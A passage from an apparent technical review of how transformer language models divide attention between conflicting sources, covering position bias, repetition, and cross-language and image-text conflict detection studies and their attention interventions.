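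In real models, the first token doesn't end up with all the influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to the residual stream, which keeps what each position already held. If each layer in the two-report example kept half of a position's own vector, after two layers the reports would have 46% and 29% of the influence, and the final position would keep the remaining 25%. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much each layer keeps and compared the predicted influence of every position with measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The predictions differed from the measurements by an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without a residual stream.

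Position encodings, which tell a model where each token is, mostly favour later material instead. A common type, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score by a penalty $m$ for every token of distance. Wu, Wang and colleagues show that after $t$ layers of their simplified model, influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m=0.1$, that is about 300 tokens after 32 layers and 600 after 64. Adding layers therefore moves the peak towards earlier material, while a stronger penalty moves it towards later material. Most current models use rotary encoding, which has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis.

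It is hard to predict whether a trained model will favor the earlier or the later source. Chowdhury found that untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks already responded most strongly to changes at the beginning and end of the input, and that Qwen2 still did after training. But in the untrained networks, the strong response at the end was to the last token, which in a typical prompt belongs to the question or an answer cue, not to the second report. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), by contrast, found that the preference for recent tokens grew with depth, while the preference for early ones was weak and faded.

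Training data also matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of an item in a list. The networks favoured earlier positions even when the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, and this preference grew with more layers. When the right item was always first or last, networks with position encodings did better at both ends than in the middle. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained models on artificial documents that state a value and later update it. How often the old value was repeated in training affected which of two conflicting values a model followed, even though all the models analysed scored at least 99.9% on ordinary tests. A preference for one source can therefore come from a rule that worked throughout training and fails only when the sources conflict in a new way.

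### Length and repetition

A longer source tends to get more attention mass, which can make up for lower attention scores. If every token scores 4 in one source and 2 in the other, the second source gets equal mass when it has $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as many tokens.

Wu, Tang and colleagues ran their repetition test on other models besides GraphGPT-7B. One was ChatTS-14B, which answers questions about time series. In its last two layers, text got 3.5 times as much attention per token as the time series did, and 16 times as much when the input held ten copies of the series. They describe this as dilution of the attention on the time series. Their ratios imply, however, that the series' total share of attention rose from about 15% to 27%, even though each copy got less.

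Repetition can influence answers too. Naphade gave models documents that opposed their original answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 76.5% of cases when the documents were paraphrases of one text, and in 67.6% when they were distinct. The effect was weaker when the input already contained a document on each side. Naphade did not measure attention, so we can't say whether the paraphrases changed answers by getting more of it. A model might also treat repeated claims as agreement between sources.

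### Causes with experimental support

Several of these explanations have experiments behind them, but few of the experiments measured how attention was divided between two conflicting sources.

| Possible cause | What experimenters changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answers | Text around the evidence (Liu) | Attention on the evidence fell; no measurement for the rivals |
| Source length | Number of copies (Wu, Tang and colleagues) | Attention per token fell and the total rose |
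| Document boundaries | Punctuation, capitals and labels (Yi and colleagues) | The attention basin disappeared |
| Order of two sources | Which came first (Naphade; Carletti and colleagues) | Answers changed, in different directions; no attention data |
| Causal mask and depth | Number of layers in small networks (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | Early items had a greater advantage in deeper networks |
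| Unmatched scales | Training data (Wu and colleagues) | Results fit the account; no direct measurement of the score gap |
| Matching wording | No test that isolates it | Proposed only |

### When an uneven split is reasonable

Attention is useful because it is selective. If the second report describes a different protest, a model that gives it half of its attention wastes most of that half. So an uneven split is a fault only if the neglected source contained relevant information that the other lacked.

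Wu, Tang and colleagues tested whether the skew toward text follows this logic. They sorted exam questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text per token, then removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15% to 20% on the questions with the smallest skew and fell from 30% to 10% on those with the largest. The model therefore seemed to favour text most on the questions where the picture helped most. But a short question raises attention per text token and may also leave more of the information in the picture. Question length could therefore produce this pattern without the model misallocating its attention. Comparing questions of equal length would test this.

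Reliability is another good reason to favour one source. Carletti and colleagues marked some summaries as based on corrupted records and removed half the values from some series. In other tests, they gave the two sources different dates. Models followed the newer source more consistently than the reliable one, so they didn't always discount evidence when they had reason to. Low attention to a corrupted summary is also reasonable only if the model has first taken in the warning.

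Whether order should affect the answer is easier to judge. If two protest reports are equally credible and swapping their order changes which figure the model gives, nothing in the evidence justifies the change. The exception is when a search tool lists its best match first, because the order then carries some information about which report is more relevant.

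## What happened when evidence was split across languages or between text and image?

If a model overlooks a source because its attention goes elsewhere, moving attention back to that source should make the model report the conflict more often. Wu and colleagues tried this in October 2025, and their study makes the strongest case for the attention hypothesis. An earlier workshop version, *Context Heterogeneity Makes In-Context Knowledge Conflicts Harder to Detect*, called the attention imbalance "the root cause" of the failures. The full paper drops that phrase but still argues that the imbalance has a causal effect.

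### The test pairs

For the language test, GPT-4o invented 400 news topics. For each topic, it wrote an English paragraph, an English question about that paragraph, and a Chinese paragraph that gives a different answer. In one pair, both paragraphs describe a new gene-editing technique for crops, but the technique raises yields by about 25% in the English paragraph and about 15% in the Chinese one.

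For the image test, Wu and colleagues took 500 photos with questions from VQA-v2, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o write a description of each photo that gave a wrong answer to its question. In one example, the question asks what a person is doing, and the text describes a snowboarder at length while the photo shows something else.

From this material they also built pairs in which both sources had the same form.

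| Pair | One source | The conflicting source |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | English paragraph | Chinese paragraph |
| English–English | English paragraph | The Chinese paragraph, translated into English |
| Chinese–Chinese | The English paragraph, translated into Chinese | Chinese paragraph |
| Text–image | Photo | False description |
| Text–text | True description of the photo | False description |
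| Image–image | Photo | Picture generated from the false description |

Within each test, the contradiction stays the same and only the form of the sources changes. Wu and colleagues also replaced Chinese with Turkish and Icelandic and got similar results.

They tested four text models or model families (Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Aya-23) and three that also accept images (GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian). The "Standard" prompt contained the two sources and the question. The "Instructed" prompt added a request to report any conflict. The "Explicit" prompt replaced the original question with a yes-or-no question about whether the two sources would give the same answer to the original.

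GPT-4o graded the answers, although it had also written the material and was itself tested on it. For grading, it was given the question and the model's answer, but not the sources, and judged whether a reader could infer from the answer that the evidence disagreed. "One report says 25% and the other says 15%" would count, even though it doesn't mention a conflict. Wu and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's grades with those of human readers.

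### Detection in same-type and mixed pairs

Models reported about 90% of the conflicts in same-type pairs but as few as 3% in mixed pairs. These two figures can't describe the same model under the same prompt, because that would be a drop of 87 percentage points, and the largest drop Wu and colleagues reported was 65%. Still, the gap appeared in every model they tested. In the language test, models detected conflicts up to five times as often when both paragraphs were in the same language as when they were in different languages. The Instructed and Explicit prompts raised detection overall but didn't close the gap.

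The same-type controls suggest that the models didn't miss these conflicts because they were bad at Chinese or at interpreting images. A model that read Chinese poorly would do even worse with two Chinese paragraphs than with one in each language, since it would have no English paragraph to fall back on. But models detected conflicts between two Chinese paragraphs about as often as between two English ones, although the question was in English both times. They also detected conflicts between two images far more often than between an image and a text. Aya-23, a model built specifically for multilingual use, did no better on the English–Chinese pairs than the other models.

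But the controls don't rule out a weakness in comparing one type of source with another. The two paragraphs about crop yields match almost sentence for sentence. When both are in English, the conflict is easy to find because nearly everything lines up except a number. When each is in a different language, few of the words match, and the model has to recognize that two sentences make the same claim before it can tell that their figures differ. A model could read both languages well and still be poor at matching claims between them.

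The image–image pairs raise a similar problem. A model shown two pictures and asked what the person is doing may well describe each in turn, saying that the person is skiing in the first and snowboarding in the second. The judge would count this as a detected conflict, because its instructions list two images that show different things as an example of a contradiction. But the model may have described both pictures without detecting a conflict. A photo with a caption gives less reason for two separate descriptions, so part of the gap may come from how people usually talk about pictures.

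Order could matter too, since Wu and colleagues found that their models tended to rely on whichever source came first. Their prompt for the language test has a slot for each paragraph, but they don't say which language filled the first slot. If it was always English, some of the apparent preference for English could be a preference for the first paragraph. Repeating the test with the paragraphs swapped would show whether this is the case.

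### Adding attention to the neglected source

Wu and colleagues next compared how much each source contributed to the model's computation, using the contribution norm averaged over all layers and heads. The English paragraph contributed more than the Chinese one in Llama-3, and the text contributed more than the image in LLaVA-NeXT. This fits the hypothesis, but the imbalance could also be a side effect of whatever makes the models fail, so they changed the attention weights while the model was running.

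Their intervention adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the logarithm of every attention weight on the neglected source, and then applies the softmax again:

$$w'_t=\text{softmax}\left(\log w_t+\epsilon\,\mathbf 1_{C_k}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf 1_{C_k}$ is 1 for tokens in the neglected source $k$ and 0 for all others. Adding $\epsilon$ to the logarithm of a weight multiplies the weight by $e^\epsilon$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

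Suppose that a head gives the English paragraph a mass of 0.30, the Chinese one 0.05, and the question and everything else 0.65. With $\epsilon=1$, the Chinese mass is first multiplied by $e\approx 2.72$ and becomes 0.136. The three masses now add up to 1.086, so we divide each of them by that:

| | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paragraph | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
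| Chinese paragraph | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The ratio of attention on the English paragraph to attention on the Chinese one falls from 6 to 2.2. Making the two equal would require $\epsilon=\ln 6\approx 1.8$, which would give each paragraph 0.24 of the attention and leave 0.52 for the rest.

The constant has the same effect as raising the source's raw attention scores by $\epsilon$. It would therefore correct the mismatch described by the unmatched-scales account if one language's scores are too low by a fixed amount. It doesn't change how a head divides its attention within the Chinese paragraph. A head that gave most of its Chinese attention to the "15%" still does, and one that gave it all to punctuation now attends more to punctuation.

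The mass a source gains depends on the mass it started with. With $\epsilon=1$, a source with a mass of 0.5 would rise to 0.73, while one with 0.0005 would reach only 0.0014. The intervention therefore moves very little mass to the neglected source in a head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink. The extra attention also comes partly from the question and the instructions, not only from the dominant source.

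Wu and colleagues applied the constant to whichever source had the smaller contribution norm. When the evidence was split across languages, detection with the Standard prompt rose by up to 43 percentage points, which they also describe as a fivefold improvement. If both figures come from the same model, its detection rate rose from around 10% to a little over 50%. When the evidence was split between text and images, detection with the Explicit prompt rose by 18 points.

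The result across languages is strong evidence that attention matters. Extra attention to the Chinese paragraph would not have helped if the models had been unable to compare a Chinese sentence with an English one at all. A simple shift in preference towards the Chinese paragraph can't explain the result either. It might have changed a model's answer from "25%" to "15%", but an answer counted as a success only if it showed that the sources disagreed.

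But a rate of a little over 50% would leave nearly half of the conflicts unreported. The remaining failures might need a better-targeted change to attention, or they might have another cause, such as the difficulty of comparing across languages. The 43-point improvement was also the largest, and Wu and colleagues report the others only in a chart.

We also can't conclude from the difference between 18 and 43 that attention matters less for images, because the two tests used different prompts, models and material. The Explicit prompt already tells the model to compare the sources, so extra attention may help less.

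Wu and colleagues also improved detection in pairs of the same type by giving more attention to whichever source came second. This suggests that the benefit isn't specific to languages or images, and that the intervention can also help when a model neglects a source because of its position. The result fits the broader hypothesis of uneven attention better than the idea that a mismatch between types causes the whole problem.

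Finally, they tried the intervention on visual questions that involve no conflict, using BLINK, which tests visual perception, and SAT, which tests spatial reasoning. Both benchmarks are hard to do well on without using the image. They varied $\epsilon$ for the image from −1 to 1 in LLaVA-NeXT 8B, which multiplied the image's attention weights by 0.37 to 2.7 before rescaling. Accuracy improved as the image got more attention, but only by 1 point on one benchmark and 2 on the other. The hypothesis predicts an improvement, but the small size of this one suggests that too little attention to the image explains few of this model's errors on ordinary visual questions, or at least few that a uniform increase can fix.

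### Training on both types at once

If attention is uneven because the two types of evidence never compete during training, then training on examples that contain both should help. Wu and colleagues tested this by arranging the same training data in two ways.

For the language test, the researchers trained Llama-3 further on Bactrian-X, a set of instructions and responses with 67,000 examples in each language. In one version, each example was in either English or Chinese, with both in the training data. In the other, they combined a Chinese instruction and an English one in each example, told the model to reply to both, and gave it both responses to learn from. They did the same with Qwen-2.5-VL, combining a text instruction with an image that had its own instruction.

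Mixing the datasets did little to reduce the attention imbalance. Putting both types of data in the same example reduced it fourfold across languages and by 34% between text and images. Conflict detection rose by 37% across languages and doubled between text and images.

The two versions being compared use the same instructions and responses, so the better result can't come from extra Chinese text or extra pictures. The examples also didn't need to contain a contradiction, so the model wasn't simply learning to say that sources disagree.

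The model may have been learning to respond to everything in its input, though. Each joined example has two parts, and the correct output always covers both. A model that learns this will tend to answer "the English report says 25%, and the Chinese report says 15%", which the judge counts as detecting the conflict. It could do this without attending to the two languages any more evenly. Its attention might also even out only because it now has to write a reply to each part.

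Wu and colleagues did not run a control that could separate these explanations. They could join two English instructions in each training example and then test the model on English–Chinese pairs. If detection rose just as much, the benefit would come from learning to answer both parts. If it rose only after training on both languages together, mismatched attention would be a much more convincing explanation. They could also use a negative $\epsilon$ to restore the old imbalance in the model trained on joined examples. If detection stayed high, more even attention had not caused the improvement.

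The contribution norm is also only a proxy for imbalance in attention. A fourfold reduction in the gap between norms could come partly from longer vectors for Chinese tokens, with a smaller change in attention itself. The intervention is less open to this doubt because it acts on the attention weights directly.

For images, the evidence also comes from different models. Wu and colleagues showed the original imbalance in LLaVA-NeXT but did the training on Qwen-2.5-VL. The two models quite plausibly behave alike, but running the measurement, the intervention and the training on one model would make the argument stronger.

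Training on joined examples also improved Qwen-2.5-VL's scores on ordinary visual benchmarks, by 2.4% on HardBLINK, 2.4% and 4.4% on two parts of SAT, and 1.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. These gains suggest that the training did more than teach the model to mention disagreements, but they don't show whether the improvement came through attention.

### Did the models also report conflicts that weren't there?

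Every test pair in the study contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues don't say how often models reported a conflict when the sources agreed.

This is a particular problem for the image result, because the Explicit prompt asks a yes-or-no question. Suppose the intervention raises the share of "no, the answers would differ" responses from 40% to 58% on conflicting pairs. If that response also becomes 18 points more common on agreeing pairs, the model has mostly become more likely to say "no", not much better at telling conflict from agreement. Disturbing a model's attention could plausibly do this, for instance by making it less sure that the two sources match.

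False alarms are less likely to explain the language result. The question in the Standard prompt was just "what is the increase in crop yield?", and a model would probably not mention a disagreement unless it had found two different figures. False alarms are still possible, but they are unlikely to account for most of the 43-point rise.

Wu and colleagues already had the material for a check using mixed pairs whose two sources agree. They had written a true description of each photo for the text–text pairs, which could be paired with the photo itself. They had also translated each English paragraph into Chinese for the Chinese–Chinese pairs, and that translation could be paired with the English original.

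*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) shows why a test of whether models notice conflicts should also include pairs that agree. It paired everyday photos with their original captions and with captions in which one detail had been changed, such as the colour of a cat. On multiple-choice questions, InstructBLIP flagged 64% of the conflicts, by far the best result among the open models, but gave the right answer for only 43% of the agreeing pairs. InternVL 1.5, also an open model, flagged about 16% of the conflicts and got 93% of the agreeing pairs right. Over both kinds of pair, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 53% for InstructBLIP and 54% for InternVL.

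Detection can also improve without much loss of accuracy on agreeing pairs. Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 15,000 examples, giving each photo a true or a false caption with equal probability. Its detection rate on open-ended questions rose from 0% to 77%, while its accuracy on agreeing pairs fell only from 93% to 91%. They didn't directly change or measure its attention. The model may have started to attend more evenly, or it may have learned to report a mismatch it could already register.

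### Newer models and conflicts between languages

The study's models all date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies have tested newer models on similar conflicts, but they mostly examine the models' answers and don't measure attention.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) reports the closest test of evidence split across languages. The researchers took two sentences that named different people in the same role, such as the original singer of an invented band, and inserted them into a collection of news articles. The sentences were in the same language or in two different ones, out of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers then asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, for the person's name.

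The models almost never gave both names. In collections of about 1,000 words, the 12 models together gave both names in 85 of 28,800 answers (0.3%) when the sentences were in different languages, and in 45 of 7,200 (0.6%) when they were in the same language. GPT-5.2 did so in none of 2,400 mixed-language cases and 2 of 600 same-language cases.

This experiment had little chance of showing the gap that Wu and colleagues found, so it isn't a clear failure to replicate it. Östling and Kurfalı told the models to answer with only the full name and set the reasoning models to their lowest effort. Without the instruction about the name, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of 3,000 cases, but that figure combines same-language and mixed pairs, so we can't tell from it whether the gap returned.

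The results show that a model can overlook a source just as thoroughly when both are in the same language. The 90% detection rate for same-type pairs seems to depend on using two short paragraphs that are entirely about the disputed event and a prompt that leaves room to mention both. When the contradiction is between two passing remarks and the user wants a name, the model can miss it even if both sources are in the same language, so an imbalance between languages can't be the main explanation for those failures.

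Östling and Kurfalı also tested whether models favored one language. They swapped the languages of the two sentences and counted how often the model's choice followed the language instead of staying with the same name. In collections of about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 followed English over Chinese 72 times and Chinese over English 5 times. Llama-3.1-8B followed Chinese 48 times and English 7 times, but in collections of 1,000 words it was about even, with 8 and 10. Wu and colleagues had found that English contributed more in the closely related Llama-3. So a preference for English isn't fixed in this family of models and can change with input length.

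These counts are out of 120 comparisons for each pair of languages (24 pairs of collections, each with questions in five languages). Östling and Kurfalı instead use 1,200, the total for all ten language pairs, as the maximum, and so conclude that language decides fewer than 10% of choices. Out of 120 per language pair, GPT-5.2's choice followed the language in about 54% of comparisons. Some of those will be accidental, since a model choosing at random would follow the language half the time, but chance wouldn't produce a split of 72 to 5.

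The language of the question also affects which source a model follows. Ki, Zhang and Cucerzan (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, built 12,000 questions from Wikipedia articles in different languages and tested eight models in five languages. When two editions contradicted each other, the models strongly tended to follow the one in the question's language. When only one edition contained the fact, the models generally used it whatever language the question was in.

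This makes it more likely that the apparent preference for English in Wu and colleagues' study, where every question was in English, was really a preference for the language of the question. That would change the explanation more than the basic finding, since the preference could still work through attention. The second result from Ki and colleagues supports the idea that competition between sources is involved, because the models could use a source in the other language well until a source in the question's language contradicted it.

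### Newer models and conflicts between text and images

The best newer models do much better on simple conflicts between a photo and its caption. In open-ended answers to the CLASH questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 92% of the conflicts, GPT-5 81%, GPT-4.1 Mini 40%, the open Qwen3-VL models about 20%, and LLaVA-OneVision almost none. The prompt instructed every model to point out any contradiction between the image and the text, so it was more like the Instructed prompt than the Standard one. The test had no text–text or image–image pairs, so we can't tell whether the mixed pairs were especially hard for the weaker models.

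The problem can remain despite high rates on this test. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests whether misleading text causes errors when models have to work out where a scene is. When asked about the conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified it in 14.2% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 32.8%. A prompt designed to defend against the misleading text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3%.

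*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, would point out faulty inputs without being asked. The faults included contradictions, missing images and unclear questions, and the models pointed them out in 33.2% of cases on average. They noticed contradictions between a text and an image more reliably than contradictions between two images.

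When newer models overlook one source, it is sometimes the caption. On the multiple-choice version of CLASH, Qwen3-VL-30B chose the image's answer 81% of the time and the caption's 13%. Older models such as LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the image in 71% of cases and the caption in 18%, although Wu, Tang and colleagues had found that this model gave text 33 times as much attention per token as images on exam questions. Its choices fit better with total attention, slightly more than half of which went to the image. But the two studies used different inputs, and a proper test would measure attention and answers on the same conflicts. If the attention hypothesis is right, the image should contribute more than the caption in models that favour images, and giving the caption more attention should make those models report more conflicts.

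A later study, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), does intervene on single heads inside newer models. It examines cases in which a false statement in the text overrides what the image shows. It uses path patching, which replaces the signal along one route through the network with the signal from a different run. In five open models, it identifies one group of heads that pushes the model towards the false text and another that pushes against it. The first group's influence is spread more widely.

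This result supports the view that attention heads help determine which source the model follows. It also suggests that adding the same constant everywhere, as Wu and colleagues did, is imprecise, because it would increase attention to the image in both groups of heads, whether or not a given head does anything useful with it. The outcome measured here was whether the model followed the false text, so the result doesn't establish that the same heads determine whether a model reports the disagreement.

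## Does the split of attention predict which answers go wrong?

If uneven attention makes models overlook sources, models should go wrong most often on the questions where their attention is most uneven. Averages can't show whether this happens. Wu and colleagues found that English paragraphs contributed more than Chinese ones across their whole test set, and that models missed many conflicts in it, but they didn't check whether the model missed the conflicts where the imbalance was largest. Three studies from 2026 compare attention with answers case by case. All three find an association, but mostly with whether the model chose the right answer, not with whether it said that the sources disagreed.

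### Rival codes in a retrieval test

Liu asks a model for the river's secret code and records the probability $p$ that it gives to the planted one, such as 4821. The loss in a trial is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p},$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability when the input contains only the statement and the question. A loss of 0 means that the surrounding text made no difference. A loss of 1.37 means that the probability fell to about a quarter, because $e^{-1.37}\approx 0.25$.

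The five models were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 when no other statement gave the river a code, and 1.38 to 3.24 when at least one rival statement did, which is 9 to 110 times as much. Liu attributes this increase to a single rival, but some of the texts with rivals had several. The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens are more informative because they are split by number of rivals. The loss was 0.03 with none, 1.37 with one (about 46 times as much), 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more.

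Attention on the planted statement also fell, from between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short input to between 0.17 and 0.31 among competing statements. Liu uses $R^2$ to measure how well attention predicts the loss. Suppose we guess the average loss for every trial and add up the squared errors. We then guess again, using the straight line that best predicts loss from attention. $R^2$ is the fraction by which the total squared error falls, so 0 means that attention doesn't help at all and 1 means that it predicts every loss exactly.

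Attention predicted loss far better than input length did. Across 126,473 trials with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of inverse attention, $\log(1/a^*)$, predicted loss with an $R^2$ of 0.35 to 0.58, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length had an $R^2$ of only 0.02 to 0.08. But even with an $R^2$ of 0.58, the typical prediction error is only about 35% smaller than if one guessed the average loss every time.

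The relationship is also steep. According to the fitted lines, halving the attention would cut the probability of the planted code to about 38% of its earlier value in Qwen2.5-0.5B and to 6% in OLMo-2-1B, compared with 50% if probability were proportional to attention. A straight line doesn't quite fit, though. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, and then rose quickly. This suggests that a source can lose a good deal of attention before the answer gets worse, although the value of 0.35 applies only to eight selected heads in one small model.

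When no rival was present, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. The losses in those trials were small, so there was little to explain. The drop could also mean that much of the overall $R^2$ comes from the difference between texts with and without a rival. But at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, every competing text contained at least one rival, and attention still explained 32% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B. So attention seems to predict more than whether a rival is present.

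Liu also found that the number of rivals added at most 0.04 to $R^2$ once attention was known. We would expect this if rivals cause errors by taking attention away. We would also want to know how much attention adds once the number of rivals is known.

It is hard to call these losses failures, however, because nothing in the input marks 4821 as the true code. A rival statement has the same form and can come before or after the planted one. When two codes are equally supported, a model does best on average by giving each a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. About half of the 1.37 loss from a single rival was therefore unavoidable. Attention here predicts which of several equally good statements the model follows. The prompt also ends with the words "The secret code of the river is", so the model has no natural way to say that the text gives two codes.

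### Conversations that go out of date

In the chat histories that Chao and colleagues wrote, the newer chat supersedes the older one, so it is the better source. In 200 scenarios the update is direct, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In another 200 it is indirect, as in the example of the broken leg.

The attention analysis covers two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and two kinds of question. One kind asks directly whether the old information still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The other is a practical request that depends on the new information, such as a commute plan for the week. The analysis excludes a third kind, which wrongly assumes the old information still holds, because the models got too few of those questions right.

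Chao and colleagues compared attention from the question to the newer chat with attention to the older one, for right and wrong answers separately. Right answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the newer chat, especially in the middle layers. Attention to the newer chat was also lower for questions about indirect updates, which the models answered less accurately.

Each group has at most 20 cases, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change its average of ratios. For the practical requests about indirect updates, Qwen3.5-9B gave only 15 right answers out of 200, so the group of right answers can't have had more than 15 cases. Chao and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic and don't claim that attention caused the errors.

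The question's attention to the two chats also can't fully explain the answers. When the experimenters asked a model the same questions five times, its scores varied somewhat. This attention depends only on the input, so it was the same each time, and the differences must arise later, while the model writes its answer.

They also measured how much the newer chat attended to the older one. This attention was much weaker, and close to what the newer chat gave to an unrelated chat next to the older one. They take this as a sign that the models don't reconcile the two chats before the question arrives. It would be surprising if they did so reliably, because each history contains 50 chats and nothing yet indicates that the user's commute will matter. The model could still compare the chats once it reads the question, because the question's tokens can draw on both. Averaging over all heads might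 also hide a few that do link the two chats.

Attending mostly to the newer chat is sensible here, because the older one is out of date for planning a commute. The study therefore supports the idea that attention to the right source, rather than balanced attention, goes with right answers.

### A false document beside a photo

Basavaraj and Chandel tested four open models on 2,000 questions about photos, once with a truthful document and once with a false one. With truthful documents, the models were right 92.5 to 94.2% of the time. When the document was false, InternVL3 replaced 35% of those right answers with the document's claim, and LLaVA-0.5B replaced 71%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger commercial model tested on 500 of the questions, replaced 34%.

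To see whether attention predicted these choices, they averaged the image share over all the layers and calculated the AUROC, a measure of how well a number separates two groups. Here, the AUROC is the probability that the image share was lower for a randomly chosen question where the model followed the document than for one where it followed the photo. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

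| Model | Questions where it followed the false document | AUROC | Change in image share when the document was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | 0.69 | +1.2 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47% | 0.77 | +1.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62% | 0.71 | +0.6 points |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 70% | 0.77 | −0.5 points |

All four models were more likely to follow the document when the photo got a smaller share of attention. The last column, however, compares the same question with a truthful and a false document. InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA-1.6 gave the photo more attention when the document contradicted it, yet Qwen2-VL still followed the false document almost half the time.

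These two results are compatible, since one compares different questions and the other compares two versions of the same question. But they count against the simple explanation that a conflict draws attention away from the photo and the model then overlooks it. On average, the conflict increased attention to the photo in three of the four models. Attention to the photo could still have fallen on the questions where the model followed the document, so it would help to report the change separately for those.

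### When favouring one source is justified

A model can be right to follow a document over a photo, for example when the photo is blurred and the document is clear. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore compare the models with an ideal observer, an imaginary reasoner that combines two independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model must use a photo and a document to decide which animal the photo shows. From the photo alone, it considers "dog" 6 times as likely as "cat". From the document alone, it considers "cat" 5 times as likely as "dog". If it had no initial preference, it should divide 6 by 5, which gives combined odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of "dog". If blur reduces the photo's odds to 2 to 1, the combined odds become 2.5 to 1 in favour of "cat", and the model should follow the document.

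Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the photo's answer against the document's claim. The experimenters measure it with the photo alone, $L(I)$; with the document and a blank image, $L(T)$; with neither, $L(\varnothing)$; and with both, $L(I,T)$. They then find the weights that best fit

$$L(I,T)-L(\varnothing)=w_I\,[L(I)-L(\varnothing)]+w_T\,[L(T)-L(\varnothing)].$$

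An ideal observer has $w_I=w_T=1$. If $w_T$ is larger than $w_I$, the model gives the document more influence than its own reading of the two sources would justify. The weights were calculated from sharp photos and from two levels of blur, with a correction for measurement noise. The last column below shows the result of applying each model's weights to the example with odds of 6 and 5.

| Model | $w_I$ (photo) | $w_T$ (document) | $w_T/w_I$ | Result in the example |
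|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dog, 1.2 to 1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | Dog, 1.9 to 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Dog, 1.2 to 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | Cat, 1.1 to 1 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | Cat, 1.2 to 1 |

So the two LLaVA models rely too much on the document, and InternVL3 too much on the photo. InternVL3's bias usually helps in this test, where the document is wrong, but it would hurt if the photo were misleading.

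These weights describe how the sources affect the answer, not how the models divide their attention between them. The two may be related, since the models that gave the document too much weight were also those whose attention moved least towards the photo, or moved away from it, when the document was false. With only four models, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

The standard also doesn't test whether the model's reading of each source is sound. A model that gives odds of 100 to 1 for whatever a document states would count as ideal even if a false document overrode a clear photo. The simple sum also doesn't describe the models very closely, explaining only 35 to 56% of the variance in their combined log-odds.

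### How difficulty could produce the association

A question's difficulty can affect attention and answers separately. If an object in a photo is small and unclear, few image tokens may match the question, so the photo gets less attention. The model may also follow the document because it can't identify the object. Low attention to the photo would then correlate with following the document, even if changing the attention had no effect on the answer.

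An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the photo always gets a 0.6 share of attention and the model follows the document 20% of the time. On hard ones, the photo always gets 0.4 and the model follows the document 70% of the time. Attention doesn't influence the answers in this example, as it doesn't vary among questions of the same difficulty. But 78% of the answers that follow the document come from hard questions, compared with 27% of those that follow the photo. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.75, about what Basavaraj and Chandel found in real models.

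Some of their questions were about which object was in the photo, some were about its colour, and others were about where one thing was in relation to another. A longer question directly lowers the image's share of attention, since the question counts as text. If the questions about position were both longer and harder, that alone would produce some of the association.

Models can also favour an answer regardless of where it comes from. To test this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired each question with a reversed one. For example, one question had a photo of a dog and a document that said "cat", and its reverse had a photo of a cat and a document that said "dog". A model that answered "cat" both times was following neither source consistently. Models gave the same answer to both questions in 28 to 41% of the 816 pairs, depending on the model. LLaVA-1.6 did this as often as it followed the document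 both times. Some answers that count as following the document therefore have little to do with it, and the model's attention in those cases would be worth examining separately.

The same data could provide a much better test, because the experimenters had already measured how strongly the photo alone supported the right answer to each question. They could compare questions of the same type with equal support and see whether a low image share still predicted that the model would follow the document. If the AUROC fell to near 0.5, difficulty would be the better explanation, whereas if it stayed near 0.75, difficulty would be much less of a concern.

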